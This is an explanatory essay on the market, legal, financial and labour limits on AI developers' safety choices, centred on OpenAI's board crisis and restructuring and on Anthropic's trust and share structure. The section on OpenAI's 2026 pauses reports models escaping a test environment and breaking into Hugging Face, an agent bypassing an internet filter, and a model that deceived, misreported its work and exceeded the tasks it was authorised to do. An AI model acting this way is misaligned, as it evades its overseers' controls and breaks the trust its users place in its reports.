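# What limits AI developers' safety choices across countries and types of company

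## What limits a company's safety choices, and why the limits have been treated as national

Executives at companies that build general-purpose AI models, which write text and code and carry out long tasks for users, regularly make safety choices. A *safety choice* is a decision that trades risk against speed, cost or revenue, such as delaying a release, restricting a use or paying for more testing. A *constraint* is a condition outside the executives' control that rules out a safety choice, makes it costly or makes it compulsory.

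Management researchers have mostly traced a firm's constraints to the country it comes from. This is its *home jurisdiction*, the country or state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters, which may be different places. But an AI developer may sell, hire, raise money and run computers in a dozen other places, and its models can do harm in still others. All of these are its *host jurisdictions*. So it's worth checking, case by case, how much of a developer's constraints the home jurisdiction explains.

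### One delay and four kinds of condition

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and plans to release it in three weeks. The staff who test for dangerous abilities find that it gives noticeably more help with breaking into computer networks than the previous model did, and they ask for two more months. Everyone in the company accepts the finding, but they disagree about what the company would lose by waiting.

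Part of what a company loses by being cautious depends on its competitors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that over 100 experts helped guide, note that a firm that delays a release for testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Formal models of competition between developers start from the same problem. The size of the loss depends on how close the rivals are. A two-month delay loses the firm little if its nearest rival is a year behind, but if an equally good model is coming out next week, customers may switch and not come back.

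The law can encourage or discourage waiting. A statute might require the extra tests, in which case rivals under the same statute have to wait too. Liability law can make a company pay for harm caused by not waiting, but for AI it is unclear how much the company would pay. Bengio and colleagues point out that harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and that responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build applications on it, the firms that deploy them and the users. Much of the harm also falls on third parties. A company that expects to pay for only a fraction of the damage has less reason to spend two months preventing it.

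Investors can also limit a company's safety choices. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which the company spends before the model earns anything. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and would pass $1 billion for the largest training runs by 2027. Executives can easily accept a two-month delay if the company has two years of cash, but probably not if it is halfway through a funding round whose price depends on the new model.

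The company may also lose staff whichever way it decides. Researchers who spent a year on the model may leave for a rival that will release their work, while testers may resign if the company releases it over their objections. Employment law affects how credible these threats are. Some employers use a *non-compete clause*, which bars an employee from joining a rival for a set period after leaving, but California law voids nearly all such clauses, so an engineer in San Francisco can usually move to a competitor immediately.

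These are the four kinds of condition. *Market* conditions come from competitors and customers, *legal* ones from legislatures, regulators and courts, *financial* ones from suppliers of capital, and *labour-market* ones from the staff a firm needs to hire and keep. The categories overlap a little (a government can be both a regulator and a large customer), but they are useful because the four kinds can come from different places. In the example, the rival, the statute, the investors and the testers could easily belong to four different countries.

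### Managerial discretion

Researchers who study such limits usually use the idea of *managerial discretion*, the range of actions a company's executives can take before a powerful outside party stops or punishes them. Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein introduced it in 1987, in a debate over whether chief executives matter. They argued that it depends on how much discretion the executives have.

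Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *Does the CEO effect differ in times of crisis?*, set the idea out as an overlap between two sets. Let $A$ be the actions that an executive knows about and could take. Let $Z$ be the actions that powerful stakeholders either approve of or cannot block, which the literature calls their "zone of acceptance". Then discretion is

$$D = A \cap Z.$$

The two-month delay is in $D$ only if it is in both $A$ and $Z$. Impatient investors can remove it from $Z$, but it can also be missing from $A$. For example, a company with nobody able to run a test for dangerous abilities doesn't have "run the test" among its options, however patient its investors are. Constraints in the sense used above mostly affect $Z$, so a complete explanation of why a company wasn't more careful must also include $A$.

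Country is only one of several things that determine the size of $D$. Kleindienst and colleagues list the executive's own traits, such as tolerance for ambiguity and political skill; features of the firm, such as a weak board or spare cash; and features of the business environment, such as fast growth and an absence of legal restrictions. Later work added national institutions. *How Formal and Informal Institutions of Middle Eastern Countries Influence Managerial Discretion* (Haj Youssef, Christodoulou and Dassler, 2015) reviews earlier findings that market growth and products which customers can tell apart widen discretion, while capital intensity and powerful shareholders narrow it. An AI developer's market is growing very fast, which should widen its discretion, but it also needs enormous amounts of outside capital, which should narrow it. Because many of these factors vary between firms,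 two developers in the same country could have quite different amounts of discretion.

### How Crossland and Hambrick tied discretion to countries

Nobody can observe discretion directly, so Craig Crossland and Donald Hambrick began with one of its consequences. If executives have a lot of room, a company's results should vary a good deal with who is in charge. If they have very little, replacing one chief executive with another should change almost nothing. The usual measure is the *CEO effect*, the share of the variance in firm performance that goes with the individual chief executive once the analyst has separated out the year, the industry and the firm:

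$$\text{CEO effect} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{CEO}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{year}}+\sigma^2_{\text{industry}}+\sigma^2_{\text{firm}}+\sigma^2_{\text{CEO}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

Kleindienst and colleagues cite a study of American companies between 1950 and 2010, in which this share rose from about 10% in the early decades to about 20% in the later ones.

Crossland and Hambrick (2007), in *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives*, compared matched samples of 100 firms each from the United States, Germany and Japan over 15 years. They expected national values, ownership structures and the way boards govern to constrain German and Japanese executives more than American ones. As they expected, the CEO effect was substantially larger in the American firms, "for good and for ill".

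Three countries are too few to show which institutions account for the differences. In *Differences in managerial discretion across countries* (2011), Crossland and Hambrick covered 15 countries and this time measured discretion itself. According to Haj Youssef and colleagues, two panels, one of international fund managers and one of academics, estimated how much discretion chief executives have in each country. The study used panels rather than asking the executives, who tend to exaggerate their own influence. The paper argues that certain national institutions go with higher discretion scores, that higher scores go with larger CEO effects, and that discretion mediates between the two, meaning that the institutions influence the CEO effect through the discretion they allow.

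Six institutions came out as related to discretion. Three are informal:

- *Individualism*. People in individualistic societies put up more readily with one person deciding alone.
- *Tolerance of uncertainty*. Where it is high, stakeholders object less to a bold or unusual move.
- *Cultural looseness*, which means that social norms are weak and breaking them brings mild punishment.

The other three are formal:

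- *Dispersed ownership*, so that no single shareholder is big enough to block a decision.
- *Common-law origin*, a legal system that descends from England's. The usual reasoning is that such systems give groups other than shareholders fewer formal rights over a company.
- *Employer flexibility*, the ease with which a company can hire, dismiss and redeploy people.

On this list, the United States appears to give chief executives a lot of freedom. But dispersed ownership is typical of publicly traded American companies. A private AI developer with a few very large investors may not have it at all, in which case the national score would overstate its chief executive's freedom.

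*Strategizing in a Focused Context* later replicated and extended the framework in six Arab countries, using 262 scores from a panel of cross-cultural scholars. However, the CEO effect itself may be smaller than earlier estimates. *Competitiveness and managerial discretion* reports that Markus Fitza challenged those estimates in 2014, calculating that they were too high because they included events outside the executive's control, chiefly luck.

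Executives' influence on company performance also changes over time within a country. Kleindienst and colleagues tracked it through the financial crisis of 2007–2009, using more than 23,000 firm-years of American data and more than 25,000 of Chinese data. On accounting measures of performance, it fell during the crisis and recovered afterwards, and the fall was steeper for firms that had little money when the crisis began. On a stock-market measure, it rose and then fell back. The pattern was similar in both countries, despite their very different institutions. A shock to the business environment can therefore shift executives' influence within a couple of years, while the national institutions behind a discretion score barely change.

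### What Ioannou and Serafeim found in 42 countries

*What Drives Corporate Social Performance?* (Ioannou and Serafeim, 2012) examined whether national institutions explain differences in how well companies treat people and the environment. This question is closer to safety than discretion is, since discretion concerns how much executives can do. The paper took its scheme from the sociologist Richard Whitley, who described each country as a "national business system" with four parts: politics, education and labour, finance, and culture.

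Their sample has 12,764 yearly observations of firms from 42 countries between 2002 and 2008, with Japan, the United States and Britain supplying the most. For each firm, they averaged two scores from the data company ASSET4, one environmental (energy use, emissions, waste, spills) and one social (injuries, training, staff turnover, donations). The resulting index of corporate social performance runs from 0 to 1, with a mean near 0.5. They regressed this index on ten national institutions, controlling for firm size, profitability, industry and other factors.

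The table gives the estimated difference in the index between a country at the 25th percentile on an institution and one at the 75th.

| Part of the national system | Institution | Change in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Absence of corruption | +0.13 |
| Politics | Laws promoting competition | −0.09 |
| Politics | Left-leaning government | −0.08 |
| Politics | Legal protection of shareholders | −0.04 |
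| Education and labour | Availability of skilled labour | −0.05 |
| Education and labour | Union membership | +0.04 |
| Culture | Acceptance of unequal power | +0.06 |
| Culture | Individualism | +0.03 |
| Finance | Reliance on debt instead of shares | −0.03 |
| Finance | Existence of a socially responsible stock index | no relation |

Some of the signs look odd without Ioannou and Serafeim's reasoning. They argue that fierce competition leaves firms with thin margins and a motive to cut corners, the same mechanism as the rival in the delay example. Scarce skilled labour helps because companies use good conduct to attract recruits. Left-leaning governments, they suggest, put social obligations into law, which leaves companies less to do voluntarily, and the index mainly measures voluntary efforts. They had predicted the opposite sign for acceptance of unequal power, and explained the result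 afterwards by suggesting that high-status executives feel a sense of noble obligation.

The paper ranks politics as most important, then education and labour, then culture, then finance. Politics is clearly first, but the ranking of education and labour above culture seems much less secure, because the two labour effects add up to 0.09 and so do the two cultural ones.

The low rank of finance doesn't show that a particular investor has little influence over a particular company, because the variables describe a country's financial system as a whole. They measure how much its firms borrow and whether its stock exchange has a responsible-investment index. The one result close to the question of investor influence is that firms with a larger share of their stock in a few hands scored worse rather than better.

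A separate calculation is more useful for predicting a single company's behaviour. Ioannou and Serafeim attributed 70% of the explainable variation in the index to the firm, 17% to the nation, 11% to the industry and 2% to the year. When they kept only the five largest firms in each country, the nation's share rose to 35% and the firm's fell to 55%. They reasonably call the national share important, since it is about as large as the industry effects on profit that made a school of business strategy famous. Still, in the full sample, differences between firms explain about four times as much of the variation as differences between nations.

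Researchers also have practical reasons for treating constraints as national. Legislatures, unions and stock exchanges are mostly national, and the available statistics on them are reported by country. Whitley also held that national business systems grow out of long histories and change slowly, which makes them convenient to treat as fixed causes. A regression requires one value per firm, so Ioannou and Serafeim assigned each firm the institutions of the country where it was incorporated. They also ran a supplementary test that added host countries, but had data for only 200 multinational firms.

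### What the two frameworks leave open for AI developers

Both frameworks describe publicly traded companies. Ioannou and Serafeim warn that private firms may respond to institutions quite differently, and several leading AI developers were private in their formative years.

Both also concern ordinary performance, which is a poor guide to rare disasters. Two developers might release the same risky model, one after careful testing and the other after almost none. If the careless release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, then in 99 cases out of 100 the two companies will look identical on profit, emissions, injuries and donations at the end of the year. An index made from such records will miss nearly all of the difference in risk that their safety choices made.

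Wide discretion also does not imply caution. An executive who has it can hold a model back for six months against the wishes of the sales department, or release it against the wishes of the testers. The CEO effect is a share of variance, so it does not show whether a country's executives are unusually careful or unusually reckless. At most, a high national score supports a prediction that developers from that country will differ more from one another.

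The leading AI developers also vary little by country. Bengio and colleagues report that 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Because most of the leading developers are in the same country, country can't explain why one of them delayed a model and another didn't.

### Directors' duties and the state of incorporation

Where a company is incorporated determines which law governs who may overrule whom inside it. Directors and senior officers owe a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty towards the company and, in an ordinary for-profit corporation, for the benefit of its shareholders. American courts don't take this to mean that directors must release a profitable product as soon as they can, though people sometimes do. Under the business judgment rule, judges generally leave a decision alone if the directors informed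 themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in it. A board is therefore legally safe if it delays a model because an accident would ruin the company, but faces more legal risk if it announces that it is giving up shareholders' money purely for the good of strangers. In practice, shareholders put more pressure on companies by voting on board members and deciding whether to fund the next training run than by suing.

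A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. In Delaware, which introduced its version in 2013, directors must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. These duties give a cautious board a legal answer to a shareholder who complains about a delay, but they don't require the board to delay anything. Only shareholders, not the people a model might harm, can sue over how directors balance these interests, and in a private company those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares. Shareholders normally still elect the directors.

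In the United States, the *internal-affairs rule* determines which state's version of these rules applies. The law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a company, its directors, its officers and its shareholders, wherever the company operates. If a developer incorporates in Delaware and has all its offices in San Francisco, Delaware law determines what its directors owe and to whom. The label "United States" in a 42-country dataset doesn't show that these two states can differ. A developer can choose the law that governs its board by incorporating in another state, without moving its offices. That choice doesn't extend to the employment law of the city where its researchers work or the liability law of the places where its models cause harm, because the rule covers only the company's internal relations.

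## OpenAI's board crisis and its restructuring

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is based in San Francisco and incorporated in Delaware. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. The directors had full legal power to dismiss him without any investor's consent, but they backed down because the staff and the money could go elsewhere.

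### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its board, so OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for training leading models. They set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped returns at a multiple of the amount invested (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary, whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

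The directors were therefore *mission guardians*, people with legal power to put a company's stated mission ahead of its investors' returns. In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote.

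### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In their announcement, they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

Many employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, some 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them. Sutskever signed the employees' letter three days after voting for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. McCauley, Sutskever and Toner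 gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed.

The directors legally controlled OpenAI's subsidiary through the nonprofit and could choose the chief executive. They could not stop employees from resigning and, because California does not enforce non-compete clauses, starting at Microsoft immediately. They also did not control Microsoft, which supplied the computers and already had rights to OpenAI's technology, though not to any future AGI. Microsoft could therefore have carried on much of the same work with the same people.

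A board that answers to humanity instead of investors can in principle let its company collapse, but OpenAI's collapse would have served the mission only if it had slowed or improved the work. Instead, the researchers would have moved to an ordinary shareholder-owned company with no nonprofit above it. The directors therefore had nothing to gain by holding out, though they legally could. In the terms of the managerial-discretion literature, the board had the power to dismiss Altman, but doing so was outside the range of actions that powerful stakeholders would accept.

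Knowing that OpenAI had its headquarters in the United States would only partly have predicted this outcome. Crossland and Hambrick's work suggests that American chief executives have a lot of freedom, and Altman had a great deal, even from his own board. They also list flexible employment among the things that widen discretion, but in November 2023 it narrowed the board's options because employees could leave easily. They could do so because of a California rule and a rich partner with spare computers, neither of which is included in a national discretion score.

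### Whether safety was the reason

Fried and Reiter say the directors acted "apparently in part" for safety-related reasons, though this is disputed. Their account is more cautious than the common description of the crisis as a fight between safety and profit.

Toner gave the best evidence that safety concerns contributed to Altman's removal. In a 2024 interview, she said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. But Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for the new board. By OpenAI's account, it found that trust had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development were not the cause.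 OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check the finding. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* quotes testimony by Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that Altman told different people opposite things, which also suggests a problem of trust.

These accounts are partly compatible. Outside directors learn most of what they know about safety tests from the chief executive, so if they can't believe him, they can't oversee safety. Still, nobody has identified a release the four directors wanted to delay or a test they wanted to pay for. They were fighting over who would make OpenAI's safety choices. The episode is strong evidence that staff and investors can defeat a board that won't explain itself, but weaker evidence that they would defeat a board that delayed one dangerous model and explained why clearly.

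### What changed in October 2025

Altman's dismissal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In September 2024 Altman left the company's Safety and Security Committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Fortune (2024) lists D'Angelo, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, among the other members.

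That December, OpenAI proposed to transfer its whole business to a public benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit to do charitable work in fields such as health and education. Former employees and legal scholars objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California were already investigating. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. According to *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026), the Foundation owns about 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

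The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and not from its 26%. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what the holder can do:

- Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell itself or its main assets, or to let other shareholders vote on the election of directors.
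- A contract gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

The committee can order safeguards or stop a release, even when OpenAI's *safety framework* would allow the release. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards it will apply. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company board's meetings as an observer.

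OpenAI's directors also have an unusual duty to consider only the mission on safety and security matters. If the committee's staff asked for two more months of testing, and the delay would cost $2 billion in sales, a director of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but an OpenAI director who voted to release the model because of them would breach the duty. On other matters, including lobbying, OpenAI's directors balance interests as those of an ordinary public benefit corporation do.

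Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, was among the sharpest critics of the outcome. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the new structure a substantial improvement on the December proposal but a downgrade from the old one, in which the nonprofit managed the business directly. It points out that two-thirds of the shareholders can also remove company directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors would therefore need at least a year to remove a majority, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. A document from September 2024 defines the committee's powers more fully, but it is not public.

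The coalition is more worried that the two boards have nearly the same members. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation could overrule the company only if its directors reversed their own decisions. The Foundation has since reduced the overlap slightly by appointing Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and to the committee. He is only a non-voting observer at the company.

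The Foundation also has a financial reason to hurry. It holds a warrant that entitles it to extra shares only if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases.

### Why two state officials set the terms

Both attorneys general had power over OpenAI through charity law, although neither regulates AI. The people a charity is supposed to help usually can't sue it, so in American law the state's attorney general acts for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings was therefore negotiating on behalf of people everywhere, although she was elected by voters in a state of about a million people.

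California could act although OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, because California's charity statute covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in the state. The internal-affairs rule, by contrast, points only to Delaware. Neither official had a national counterpart. The federal tax authority can withdraw a charity's tax exemption, but no federal agency approves an AI developer's corporate structure.

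The two officials could have gone to court to block the restructuring, and Latsonas reports that they raised the possibility. A long court fight would have put OpenAI's funding at risk, because SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had said that a planned $40 billion funding round could shrink to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025. This deadline strengthened the two American states' bargaining position.

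Jennings had opened her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser. She and Rob Bonta, her Californian counterpart, made their consent conditional on the Foundation's appointment power, the mission-only duty on safety and the committee's power to halt releases. Under Bonta's agreement, the Foundation must also give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a move of either headquarters out of California. This gives the state time to sue but no power to veto the change. The Foundation's directors must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter.

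Frazier, writing five months before the deal, argued that this was the wrong way to govern such companies. He thinks that state attorneys general lack the resources, that different states will produce conflicting rules, and that Congress should offer AI developers a federal charter instead. In this case, the two offices avoided conflicting rules by coordinating and agreeing on one structure. His objection about resources is stronger, because to enforce the safety duty, a state's lawyers might have to show that the committee wrongly allowed a dangerous model to be released, and they would need people who can judge a model's test results.

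The two officials could demand these conditions because OpenAI's founders had set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Neither could have demanded them from an ordinary company in the same city, so knowing only that OpenAI was American would not have been enough to predict them.

### Musk v. OpenAI

In 2024, Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission himself by suing the company, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves from it. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the 2025 restructuring. Press accounts of the amount he sought range from $79 billion to $150 billion.

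On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury in Oakland found that Elon Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, along with a related one against Microsoft. The verdict form shows that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

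Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that an antitrust question about how OpenAI and Microsoft raised money was still open in May. Unless an appeal succeeds, the restructuring stands, and the two attorneys general remain the main outsiders who can enforce the Foundation's duties.

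### Do mission guardians do too little or too much?

Critics of OpenAI's structure usually complain that the company will put profit first whatever its documents say. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that OpenAI has functioned as a for-profit company at least since November 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic, Weissman, who calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. On this view, the mission's guardians do too little because they gain nothing by pursuing it, while founders, investors and employees with shares press them to give way.

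Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much. Guardians don't answer to investors and have no financial stake in making good decisions, so they can both harm investors and defeat their own mission. Fried and Reiter found only one precedent for OpenAI's arrangement, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes privately. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they considered sales there inconsistent with the mission. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their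 Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, which secured the sales the directors had tried to stop.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly destroyed the value of investors' stakes in 2023. Sutskever and Murati later left to start competing companies, and their departures may have made OpenAI less safe. Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce this risk, since investors still can't remove the Foundation's directors. They prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of stockholders can abolish the trust that appoints directors.

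The argument rests on two cases, and in both it's hard to tell what caused the damage. Other problems also affected Unilever's share price in those years, including a failed bid for a large health-products business. The departures from OpenAI may have weakened its safety work, but some of that work may have continued at the new companies. It's also unclear whether giving investors a way to remove the guardians would have helped in 2023, since the staff reversed the board's decision in five days without one.

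The two views also conflict less than they seem to. In both of Fried and Reiter's examples, the guardians lost to people who controlled money or labour, as the critics of profit would expect. But the guardians clearly weren't harmless to investors, as they would have been if profit always won. Both cases better fit the narrower claim that guardians can do sudden, expensive things but can't make them last when the people and assets they depend on can leave. A power to delay one release may be more durable than a power to dismiss a popular chief executive, because most employees can tolerate a two-month delay.

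### The committee's record and the 2026 pauses

The Safety and Security Committee is not publicly known to have stopped or delayed anything. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, asked Kolter whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer, saying its proceedings are confidential, but confirmed that the committee can ask for delays until the company adds certain safeguards.

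OpenAI did make several safety choices in 2026 that delayed its own training. In July its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI announced a two-week pause on 18 August. The pause applied to the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its newest models for deployment. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of this training until 28 August. A broader pause followed in late September, after an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

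On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Rai mentions other incidents under review at the time, including one involving an Australian health database.

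Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained why the model was shelved. Jain is a manager, not a member of the committee, and no public account credits the committee with that decision or with the pauses. The committee may still have influenced them. Staff who expect it to refuse a model may withdraw the model first, and confidentiality would hide a formal order. Because outsiders can't tell whether the committee played a part, the 2026 decisions don't show whether the new structure has made OpenAI more careful.

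OpenAI gave up a flagship launch one day before its annual developer conference, which counts against the strong claim that companies always put profit first. But the sacrifice was smaller than it looks. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, had added two more models the week before, and said that others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product for business customers, so a company interested only in profit might have made the same choice.

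### The delayed share listing

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. In June 2026 it was considering a delay to 2027 because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). In November, Brockman said that the company would list when it felt the time was right, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. The most recently reported date is the first half of 2027, given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (1 December 2026), which names no source. It also reports that OpenAI has cut its current fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and the valuation it is seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

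A listing would leave the Foundation's Class N shares in place, but it would make it much easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit and mission. While OpenAI is private, shareholders need a 2% stake to sue, which would cost $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Once it is listed, Delaware law lowers the threshold to $2 million worth of shares. A suit should fail if it challenges a safety decision, because the directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when making one. It could succeed more easily if it challenges a decision where the directors must balance profit and mission, so they would have a new reason to care whether a court would class a delay as a safety decision.

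## Anthropic's trust, its investors and its revised promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in San Francisco, as OpenAI is. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers spent the weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reported in 2024 that he told them it couldn't, partly because even the directors whom Anthropic's mission guardians appoint owe duties to its stockholders.

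In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if the safeguards for them weren't ready. In February 2026, it made that promise depend on how far ahead of its competitors it was.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to guard the company's mission. The five trustees own no shares in Anthropic. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's executives picked the first five, and the trustees now choose their successors in consultation with the company.

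*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one vacancy in late October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, did make his career in that field, but he left in 2024 and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

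The trust's single Class T share lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic must also notify the trust of actions that could significantly alter the company. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and its disclosed powers don't include holding back a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release itself, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to replace directors until the board agreed to stop one.

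Even the trust's majority is weaker than it sounds. In early October 2026, the trust was entitled to fill four of the seven board seats but had filled only three, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Stockholders had elected the other three directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Under the rules for the listed company, the trust elects three directors alone and nominates a fourth. The board's nominating committee must consent to appointing or removing that fourth director, and the founders will probably control the committee, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the founders opposed a delay, they could deny the trust the fourth director it would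 need to impose one.

### Who can abolish the trust

A supermajority of stockholders can rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic describes this as a failsafe in case the trust's design is flawed. The required majority rose as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, hold non-voting shares, which Israel told TIME means they can't start such a vote or be counted in it.

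This "kill switch" is the main reason Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's. They expect the threat of removal to deter the trustees from anything as drastic as dismissing a popular chief executive. But it could also deter them from being careful. If the trust's directors held back a model for six months, the delay would cost money to the people who vote on whether the trust survives.

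When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it changed who can use the switch. It now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the total |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters, through one share |
| T | The trust | Elects the trust's directors, through one share |
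| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few special matters |

Only Classes A and N carry a right to profits. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards a vote on the trust, no supermajority is possible without them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees' votes on such matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which probably favours staff who care about the mission. Fried and Reiter's reassurance that investors can remove the guardians therefore seems to hold only if the founders agree.

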